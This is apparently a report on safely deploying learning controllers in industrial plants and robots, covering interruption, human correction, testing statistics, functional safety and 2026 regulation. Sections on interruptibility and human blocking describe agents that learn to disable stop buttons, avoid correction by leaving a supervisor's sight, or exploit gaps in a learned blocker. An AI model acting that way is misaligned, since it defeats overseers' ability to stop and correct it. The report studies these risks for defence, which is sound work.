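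When the engineers calibrated the simulator, several of its parameters ended up at the edge of the allowed range, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. Lademann, Clement and colleagues report in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that an earlier version was off by 13.3% for electricity and 11.6% for gas over a day. They tested that version with the conventional rules running the plant. If they tested the newer version the same way, its small errors were also measured under those rules, and it could be less accurate when an agent charges and discharges the heat store all day. The agent also relied heavily on the store, whose contents it could only estimate.

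Engine runs averaged 4.4 hours in simulation and 10.8 hours on the real plant, which is another sign that the agent met conditions it hadn't seen in training. The runs may have been longer because the real tank was colder than the agent's training had prepared it for, so the engine had to keep running.

The shortfall was not dangerous. In production mode the target is 70 °C, and the fallback controller takes over only if the middle of the buffer tank drops below 45 °C or rises above 85 °C, so the agent could deliver heat a few degrees too cool for days without triggering the fallback. A plant that depends on its heat supply needs a second, tighter trigger for poor performance, such as an average shortfall of more than 2 degrees over a day.

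Operators might have caught the problem earlier if they had entered the agent's suggestions by hand for a few weeks, because they would have noticed that one engine never ran and that the store kept changing direction. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept a pattern so different from the familiar rules. Under ENEOS's test, the agent would have gone back to training because its behaviour was hard to explain.

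### How far to trust the savings

Yokogawa reports that the ENEOS agent reduced steam use by 40%. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't cover the whole plant. For Fadhili, Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use. These are initial results from October 2025, when the detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement doesn't give a baseline.

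All of these figures come from the companies. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* repeats the original announcement (JSR owned the Yokkaichi plant at the time), and Yokogawa sponsored the magazine's later report. Sakura works for the customer, so his account is more useful than the supplier's alone, but his company also has a stake in the project. ENEOS's decision to keep using the agent for four years is probably the best evidence that it works, but it is weak evidence for the 40% figure, since even a much smaller saving might justify keeping it.

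Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of heating and cooling in buildings. They judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates. Reported savings tended to be higher when researchers compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one, controlled only part of a building, or tested for less than a week. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests of under a week and 22% in longer ones.

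Short tests mislead partly because buildings and tanks store heat. A new controller can take over a warm building and let it cool, so that the old controller has to reheat it. Darmstadt's three-day runs began with different tank temperatures, which could have helped or hurt the agent. The cost difference of 0.3 cents is too small to settle which controller is cheaper, though the larger shortfall is harder to dismiss. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* describes the data the team published, which other researchers can use to examine the trial.

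The cooling experiments by Luo and colleagues avoid all three problems. Their savings of 9% and 13% are also close to the average of 15% that Khabbazi and colleagues found in reliable tests on commercial buildings, which makes them more believable. But this agreement doesn't show that the savings required reinforcement learning, because most of those tests used predictive control, and only about 14 of the 104 papers tried reinforcement learning. In a real test of home energy systems, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024, *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*) found that simple rules, machine learning and optimisation led to equal costs.

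A plant also has to subtract the cost of getting the agent to work, which only 13 of the 104 papers report or discuss. Luo and colleagues found that no ready-made algorithm worked without substantial changes, and they spent much of their effort dealing with faulty sensor data and contradictory constraints. The ENEOS project took 18 months to automate two valves.

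## How people stop and correct the agent

The operators at ENEOS could stop the agent at any time and run the column by hand. People working beside a robot arm have far less time to react, and the wrong kind of stop can injure someone. If the agent is still learning, a stop also becomes part of the experience it learns from.

### Four ways to take control away

| Intervention | What starts it | What the machine does | How it resumes |
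|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a dedicated button | Stops quickly and cuts power to the motors | A person resets the button, then gives a separate start command |
| Protective stop | A safety device, such as a light curtain | Brakes, and may keep the motors powered | Once the cause has gone, automatically or after a reset |
| Pause | A person or a program | Halts under ordinary control | On command |
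| Handover of control | An operator takes over, or the agent leaves its permitted range | Keeps running under a person or the fallback controller | When a person or a preset rule returns control |

A pause command usually runs through the same software as the agent, so it may do nothing if that software has crashed. Nobody should reach into a machine that is only paused.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. Category 2 brakes it and leaves the power on, so a robot arm, for example, can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

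### When cutting the power does harm

A walking robot needs power to stay upright. If a 70-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, while the energy limit for a blunt contact with a person's chest is 1.6 joules. Such a robot should crouch or sit down before its motors lose power, unless waiting would be more dangerous than the fall.

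A robot arm typically has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off. This stops the arm from dropping, but if the gripper has pinned a hand to the table, the locked arm keeps it there. The arm needs to back away before it locks, or someone nearby needs a way to release the brakes. At the stiffness used earlier for a hand, backing away by one millimetre reduces the force by 75 newtons.

Stopping an agent that controls a chemical reactor must leave the cooling pumps running, because a reaction that gives off heat continues after the pumps stop. If the mixture warms by 2 °C a minute without cooling and becomes uncontrollable 20 °C above its present temperature, the operators have at most ten minutes to act, and probably less, because most reactions speed up as they warm.

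Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends that engineers approve a safe way to end each action in advance. To find one, they can work out what gravity, pressure, heat and the load would do if the agent's commands stopped partway through the action. They then choose a state in which the machine can safely remain, and list what must stay powered until it gets there. The table applies these steps to the handover robot.

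| Phase | Safe state | Way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting by the tray | Standing still, motors off | Cut the power once the brakes hold |
| Approaching the palm | Standing still, clear of the hand | Brake along a failsafe trajectory |
| Touching the palm | Gripper open and clear of the hand | Stop pushing, open the gripper and back away |
| Carrying the screw away | Standing still, still holding the screw | Brake and keep the gripper closed |

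Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a supervisor just wants the robot to stop working, the robot can usually finish a gentle exit. If it has lost track of where people are, it has to stop without relying on their positions.

Engineers can test these exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and checking whether the robot follows the approved plan. But random tests can miss short phases. If contact lasts 0.2 seconds of a six-second handover, 100 random stops will hit it about three times on average and have a 3% chance of missing it completely. Engineers should also trigger stops deliberately during contact.

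### How interruptions distort learning

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past the workbenches or a long route around them. A delivery earns a reward of 10 by the short route and 7 by the long one. On half of the short trips, a worker carrying something hot presses a button that sends the robot back, and the trip earns nothing. The short route therefore earns only 5 on average, so the agent learns to avoid it, even though the workers only wanted the robot out of the way for a moment.

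*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a similar example of a warehouse robot that people must carry indoors whenever it rains. The paper also warns that an agent could learn to disable its stop button. The delivery robot might learn something less drastic, such as crossing the work area when no one is looking.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can cause a different distortion. If workers mostly send the robot back when the area is crowded, the remaining trips are mostly from quiet periods, and the agent will underestimate how long the route takes.

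#### The 2016 definition

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy rather than as an event in its surroundings. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button. Let $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ be the policy the agent must then follow, such as "turn back", and let $\theta_t$ be an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. The agent's behaviour is then

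$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 and for which

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left(V_t^{\pi^*} - V_t^{\pi}\right) = 0$$

with probability 1. Here $V_t$ is the expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards without further interruptions, starting from the situation the interrupted agent has really reached, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for an agent that nobody interrupts. In other words, the agent eventually chooses as well as if nobody would ever stop it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap disappears.

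#### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target, but they calculate the target differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

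Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state $s'$. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the agent really takes there.

Halfway along the short route, the delivery robot can continue, which earns 10, or turn back, which earns 0. An interruption forces it to turn back. Without discounting, Q-learning values the short route at 10, because continuing is still the best action at the halfway point. Sarsa's target is 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the others, so its estimate settles around 5, below the 7 for the long route. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced a different action.

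The protection depends on accurate records. If the button makes the robot turn back but the software logs that the robot continued and earned nothing, the estimate for continuing falls to 5 and Q-learning abandons the short route as well.

#### What the result leaves open

Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so $\theta_t$, the probability that it obeys an interruption, must stay below 1 while it learns. One sufficient schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore an interruption signal 7% of the time after a million steps, although holding the button down repeats the signal at each step. An emergency stop has to work every time, so engineers should wire it separately and accept that the agent may learn less about the situations in which people use it.

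The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The second assumption fails after an injury because the agent can't return to the state before the injury. The result holds only in the long run, whereas a robot works beside people from its first day. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but that agent can't be run on a computer. They leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, such as constrained policy optimization.

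They also leave scheduled stops for future work. If a plant shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should put down its load beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare. It also has no reason to protect the stop button, and might drive over the button's cable if that were the shortest route.

Interruptions cause further complications when there are several robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies agents that people can interrupt independently. If a worker stops one delivery robot in a doorway, the robots behind it also lose time, and they may learn to avoid the doorway even though nobody has interrupted them.

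### Blocking bad actions by hand

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep an agent from ever making a serious mistake while it learned. They used three Atari games and counted certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over blocking catastrophic actions.

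In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still played well. Agents that were penalised but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, the team traced this to forgetting. Once an agent learned to avoid the mistake, it stopped seeing examples of it, forgot that the mistake was bad, and had to repeat it to relearn this.

In the game Road Runner, blocking dangerous actions cut the agent's deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The agent could still score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level, and it eventually found a corner of the screen where an early version of the blocking network failed to recognise the danger. An agent maximising reward can therefore find gaps in a learned blocker.

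Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the network needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the mistake, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, they expected at least a year.

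As the agent becomes safer, a person has to wait longer for an action that needs blocking. Later work with real robots mostly uses people to speed up learning rather than to prevent every mistake.

### Correcting a real robot as it learns

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the HIL-SERL system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises and is rewarded only for success, while the person can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from all the data the robot collects while practising. People intervene often at first and less as the policy improves. The team advises against long takeovers that finish the task, because the agent then overestimates how well it was doing.

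HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every reported task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies trained to imitate a similar amount of human data averaged about 50%. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the team gave demonstrations but no live corrections, because the movement was too fast for a person to intervene usefully.

Two systems from autumn 2026 need less time or less human effort. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human actions to estimate which situations are promising, then lets the agent look for improvements near those actions without penalising it for departing from them. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the corrections. A second learning program chooses between letting the policy act, steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and running a scripted routine. It regularly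 lets the policy act without help to test how much the policy has learned.

| Task | System | Training time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | HIL-SERL | 1 h | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | HIL-SERL | 2 h | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | HIL-SERL | 6 h | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | ReF-HIL | 18 min | 100% |
| Routing a two-branch cable | ReF-HIL | 62 min to reach 90% | 95% |
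| Inserting a USB plug | UniIntervene++ | 29 min | 97% |
| Moving a ring | UniIntervene++ | 131 min | 88% |

HIL-SERL's success rate varied widely between laboratories. Lin and colleagues reported an average of 84% on their own five tasks, with a person in control for 54% of training steps. In tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues, its success rate never exceeded 17%. The tests used different tasks, training times and operators, and teams tend to know their own system best.

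Many newer systems treat a correction as a sign of failure. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step just before a person intervenes. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention, with the largest penalty on the last. The agent therefore learns to avoid being corrected, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent.

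Penalizing an agent for being corrected is reasonable as long as the agent can avoid corrections only by doing the task better. It becomes dangerous if the agent can also avoid them by moving out of the supervisor's sight. Designers can limit that risk by using task corrections for training and keeping emergency stops out of the reward.

### When a supervisor is a real safeguard

Even attentive people are inconsistent about when to step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

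In the earlier separation example, a robot moving at 1 m/s needed 0.89 metres of separation, before allowances, with a safety system that reacted in 0.1 seconds. If the robot relied instead on a supervisor who reacted in 0.8 seconds, the time Saunders and colleagues measured per observation, the distance would grow to 2.71 metres. The robot can't take a screw from someone's hand at that distance, so a supervisor can't replace automatic protection against contact and clamping.

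People also struggle to keep watching when little happens. In the ring task, a person steered the robot for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes. If a robot does 1,000 handovers a day and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, its supervisor sees a real emergency about once every ten days. Even motivated experts make mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found errors in the labels from their own shifts. Spending 20 minutes correcting labels and then retraining cut the agent's death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 20.

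Reliable machines also encourage too much trust. The worker killed in 2018 had watched two harmless robot cycles and had reason to expect a third. That year, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver instead.

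Automatic protection therefore makes the most sense where harm happens within a second or two and engineers can state the limit in advance. But an automatic system covers only the hazards its designers thought of. A person can notice smoke, a frightened visitor or a crate that isn't in the shield's model, and can recognise that the robot is earning its reward in a way nobody intended. People can also judge slow processes well. The Darmstadt heating agent acts every three minutes, so an operator has time to look at the trend and ask a colleague.

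Taking over from a robot is harder than stopping it, because the person has to understand what it is doing. Where the process allows, the robot should slow down or reach a safe state before it hands over control, and it shouldn't rely on the person being ready.

A site that relies on supervisors can add an enabling switch for work close to a moving arm. A person must hold the switch in a middle position, and the arm stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. Holding the switch doesn't prove that the person is watching, so the site should also stage occasional faults when nobody is within reach of the arm, and record how many the supervisors catch and how quickly.

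## Testing, certifying and monitoring the agent

Site managers have to decide whether a robot is safe enough before people work beside it, so they can't wait for accidents to find out. Trials help, but even a long series without a mistake reveals little about rare failures.

### How much a clean series of trials shows

The handover robot kept within its force limit in all 360 trials with people. Suppose each handover has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the handovers are independent. The chance of $n$ handovers without a violation is then $(1-p)^n$, and the usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

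$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no violations in 360 handovers, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.83%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 360 without a violation would happen less than one time in twenty. At 1,000 handovers a day, a rate of 0.83% would mean about eight violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that.

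All the measured forces were below 10 newtons, which is more reassuring than 360 readings of 49 newtons would be. But a rare violation might have a quite different cause, such as a frozen camera image, and then the gentle contacts would be little help in predicting it.

| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
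| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

A good robot, with a true violation rate of 0.1%, has a 26% chance of failing a test that requires 299 trials without a violation. After a failure, the team will be tempted to repeat the test, but a robot with a rate of 1% has an 18% chance of passing at least one of four attempts. Teams should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt.

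#### Repeated trials with the same people

The 360 handovers came from 12 people who did 30 each, so they weren't independent. If the robot handles one person's first handover well, it will probably handle that person's next 29 well too. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). The formula is only a rough guide when there are no violations, because $\rho$ is then a guess. The table shows the upper bound for the study's design and for another with the same total.

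| $\rho$ | 12 people, 30 handovers each | 72 people, 5 handovers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 4.1% |

Adding people to the test is therefore much more useful than adding repetitions. If the robot mishandles one person in ten, for example because of how they hold their hand, a random group of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody affected. With 72 people, the chance is about 0.05%. Neither figure applies if the sample excludes the people at risk. The study's participants were all healthy and were told to be cautious, so the bound doesn't cover a tired worker with a tremor.

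Public demonstrations are even weaker evidence. A polished demo shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions, as Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. His main source works for a company that sells training data and so has an interest in the argument, but the statistics support it.

#### Failures per million hours

For a machine that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of $3/T$ failures per hour after $T$ hours without one. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a robot would have to run for about three million hours (342 years) without one. A hundred robots running day and night could do it in three and a half years, but only if nobody changed the policy during that time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

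### What simulation, search and proof can add

A simulator can run three million hours of work, but the resulting bound applies to the real robot only to the extent that the simulated hands, sensors and brakes behave like the real ones.

Simulation is more useful for rare situations that engineers can describe. Suppose the policy presses too hard only when a hand rises faster than 1 m/s, and recordings from the site show this in one handover out of 10,000. Random simulation would waste nearly all its runs on slow hands. If engineers simulate only fast ones and 50 runs out of 1,000 break the limit, the overall rate is $0.05 \times 0.0001$, or five violations per million handovers. The general method, importance sampling, weights each simulated case $x_i$ by how common it is at the site, $f(x_i)$, relative to how often the test includes it, $g(x_i)$:

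$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{violation in } x_i].$$

The estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If fast hands are ten times as common as that, violations are ten times as common too. The estimate also leaves out any failure that happens with slow hands.

When engineers don't know which situations are dangerous, they can use an optimisation program to search for them. The program varies the path of the hand, the camera delay and the friction, measures how close the robot comes to its limit, and moves towards the worst cases. This finds failures much faster than random testing, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the cases aren't typical. If the search finds nothing, there may be no failures to find, or the program may have got stuck. Engineers can test the search by planting a known fault, such as weak brakes, and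 checking whether the program finds it.

A formal proof covers every case, including ones nobody thought to simulate, as long as its assumptions hold. The proof for a shield, for instance, doesn't depend on the policy. What remains is the chance that an assumption fails, and the total can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}).$$

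This makes testing easier, because braking distance and camera delay are simpler to measure than the behaviour of a neural network in every possible situation. It also gives the site a list of what to keep measuring after the robot starts work.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is protection that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a scanner that stops a robot when it detects a person. The scanner, the controller that processes its signal and the part that stops the motors together perform one safety function. ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for such control systems, grades each function by its average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave people without that protection.

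| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free time needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fewer than 100 | 3.4 years |
| b | Fewer than 10 | 34 years |
| c | Fewer than 3 | 114 years |
| d | Fewer than 1 | 342 years |
| e | Fewer than 0.1 | 3,420 years |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. For collaborative robots, it is commonly level d.

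Instead of testing for 342 years, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, which manufacturers know from life tests and long use. Engineers also add redundancy to lower the rate. Suppose two independent sensors each fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the controller compares them every hour. Both would fail within the same hour about once in ten billion hours. In practice, some causes, such as dust or a power surge, disable both at once. If 2% of failures have such a shared cause, the pair fails 0.2 times per million hours, which is low enough for level d. If 20% do, the pair fails twice per million hours, which is too often for level d.

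This calculation works badly for neural networks. A sensor wears out at random, whereas a network that fails to detect someone in grey overalls against a grey wall will make the same mistake each time. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that scene occurs. A second network trained on similar images may well miss the same person, so the share of failures common to both networks could be far above 20%.

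#### Keeping the policy out of the safety function

Most designs avoid the problem by giving the learned policy no safety function. The policy controls where the arm goes, and separate certified equipment limits its speed and stops it when someone comes too close. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for this division in its title, and ENEOS followed the same principle at its chemical plant.

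As with a shield, engineers have to prove only a small, fixed part of the system correct, and can retrain the policy without certifying the protection again. A bad policy then makes the robot slow or useless instead of dangerous.

#### When protection depends on perception

The separation is easy to maintain when the protection only has to detect that something is there. A laser scanner at ankle height can stop a robot whenever anything comes within a metre. But a robot that is allowed to touch an open palm but not a face must distinguish the two, which usually takes a camera and a neural network. If the speed limit depends on the network's output, the network is part of the safety function.

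Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine that a forklift's AI, which is supposed to recognise people and trigger the emergency brake, misses a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists automatic collision avoidance and vision systems that detect people among the AI that can affect a machine's safety.

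Walking robots fall when their power is cut, so staying upright is part of protecting people. If a learned policy keeps the robot balanced, as in Figure's humanoid, safety still depends on that policy even if the robot has a separate stop button.

For arms and wheeled robots, a reasonable compromise is to use learned perception only to make the robot more cautious. Certified equipment enforces a speed limit that would be acceptable whichever body part the robot hit, and the camera network can slow the robot further but never speed it up. The robot will take longer to do its work. A site that can't accept the delay has to certify the perception system, which will probably be much harder than certifying a scanner.

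### Law and standards in December 2026

#### The Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive. Machines lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on it. Machinery designed specifically for temporary research use in laboratories is exempt, but a pilot on a working production line doesn't obviously qualify.

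The regulation requires an outside body to assess machinery's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if that behaviour comes from machine learning and performs a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The requirement doesn't cover a learned policy with no safety function, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned policies separate from safety functions.

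The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it as covering trained models even if they are frozen, meaning they stop learning, before the machine goes on sale. The wording can also support a narrower reading, since the regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after sale, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a manufacturer whose frozen network detects people should plan for outside assessment, because redesigning a finished product would cost far more.

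Several requirements apply to self-evolving control systems whether or not the learned part performs a safety function:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times.
- Changes that the machine makes to its own settings, including while it is learning, must not create a hazard.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make sure that these remain available for a year.

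The third requirement matters for shields that relax their limits as measurements come in. A manufacturer would have to show that no relaxation could endanger anyone, and a proof prepared in advance would help.

The regulation also requires designers to reduce psychological stress, avoid monitoring tasks that demand long periods of concentration and, where relevant, have the machine communicate what it is about to do and why. An emergency stop may back up other protective measures but not replace them.

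#### What the AI Act now requires of machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of them. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act has separate dates for listed uses such as biometrics (2 December 2027) and for AI in other regulated products (2 August 2028).

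Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers will lack AI-specific protection in the meantime. They are right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent yet of the AI Act's rules on training data and quality management. But it does have requirements for self-evolving systems, so they go too far in suggesting that it has nothing specific to AI. The forklift they describe would probably need a log of its safety decisions from January 2027 if its AI counts as self-evolving. However, the log is only for a national authority to check compliance, so the driver's safety representative would have no right under the regulation to see it.

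They also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The 2026 text says that AI used only for convenience or better performance has no safety function, and it relies on the provider's declared purpose. Emergency braking for collisions should still count, because its purpose is to prevent injury. A component also counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its declared purpose.

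Manufacturers may use AI Act standards to show compliance until there are standards for machinery. This helps little at present because standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

#### American practice

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has long had no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules on guarding and lockout, and employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Industry standards provide the detail, mainly ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 (the American version of ISO 10218) and R15.08 (for industrial mobile robots). In *Q&A*, Mattalian (2026) interviewed a leader of the trade association behind both standards about what manufacturers should consider before installing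 new systems.

An American employer can therefore often install a learning robot without outside approval. The site's own tests and records then matter more, because they may be the only independent check on the supplier's claims.

#### Which standard covers which robot

| Robot and place | International standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a factory | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Published in 2025 |
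| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other mobile robot in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Robot that must balance, in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot in a home or public place | ISO 13482 | Published |

Like Part 1, ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes hazards that arise when members of the public enter an industrial installation, and hazards from the travel of a mobile base carrying a robot arm. A factory that gives tours past its handover robot therefore can't rely on that standard alone.

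The largest gap in existing standards is for robots that must balance. BSI, the British standards body, explained in its notice of a proposed standard for these robots that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard would apply to robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft. It covers only the robots themselves, and a second part will cover their installation.

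Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work on the draft began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. European committees have been preparing a European version since January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The related standard for other industrial mobile robots is with an ISO working group and is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

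*Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) summarises a guide that reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. Koetsier nevertheless expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months. Until a standard exists, manufacturers of humanoids have to justify each protective measure from their own risk assessment.

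#### China's draft

China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft, open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026, covers capability tests, safety governance, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot. It is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't yet limit how hard a humanoid may push someone.

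The identifiers could help investigators find other robots that share a faulty part or policy. But many robots will be at work before most of the standards exist, because in June the ministry and another regulator launched an initiative that aims for regular deployment in typical settings by the end of 2026.

### Monitoring the robot in service

A test result applies to the people, equipment and policy tested, and all of these change, so the site has to keep collecting evidence after approval. For each handover, the log should include the policy version, what the agent observed, the action it requested, the action the robot carried out and the peak force. When the shield intervenes, the log should also include the reason and data from the preceding half-minute.

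The site should also log near misses, using a definition that doesn't depend on personal judgment. For the handover robot, a near miss could be any contact above 10 newtons, a level none of the 360 trials reached. There is no fixed ratio of near misses to injuries, but a rise in near misses is a reason to look for the cause. Workers will report more of them if managers don't use the logs to judge how fast people work. This restriction is easier to keep if the site stores hand positions instead of video.

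#### Detecting drift

Suppose the shield normally intervenes in 20 of 1,000 handovers a day. If interventions are independent, chance alone would produce 34 or more on about one day in a year, so 34 is a sensible level for an alarm. Fewer than eight interventions should also trigger an alarm, because the shield or its log may have stopped working or people may have started to avoid the robot, though the robot may also have improved.

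A daily alarm is slow to detect a gradual change. A running total, called a cumulative sum, is better:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 23),$$

where $x_t$ is the number of interventions on day $t$. At the normal rate the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the rate rises to 26 a day, the total grows by about three a day and passes an alarm level of 20 in about a week. The daily alarm would typically take about two.

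Drift can begin before the shield has to act. During acceptance tests, engineers can record the hand speed that only 1% of readings exceed. If 3% of readings exceed it six months later, people are moving faster than they did in the tests. Weekly measurements of the braking distance can show changes in the machine. At a heating plant, engineers can compare each day's temperatures with the simulator's predictions. This comparison would have quickly revealed the mismatch in Darmstadt.

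#### Responding to an incident

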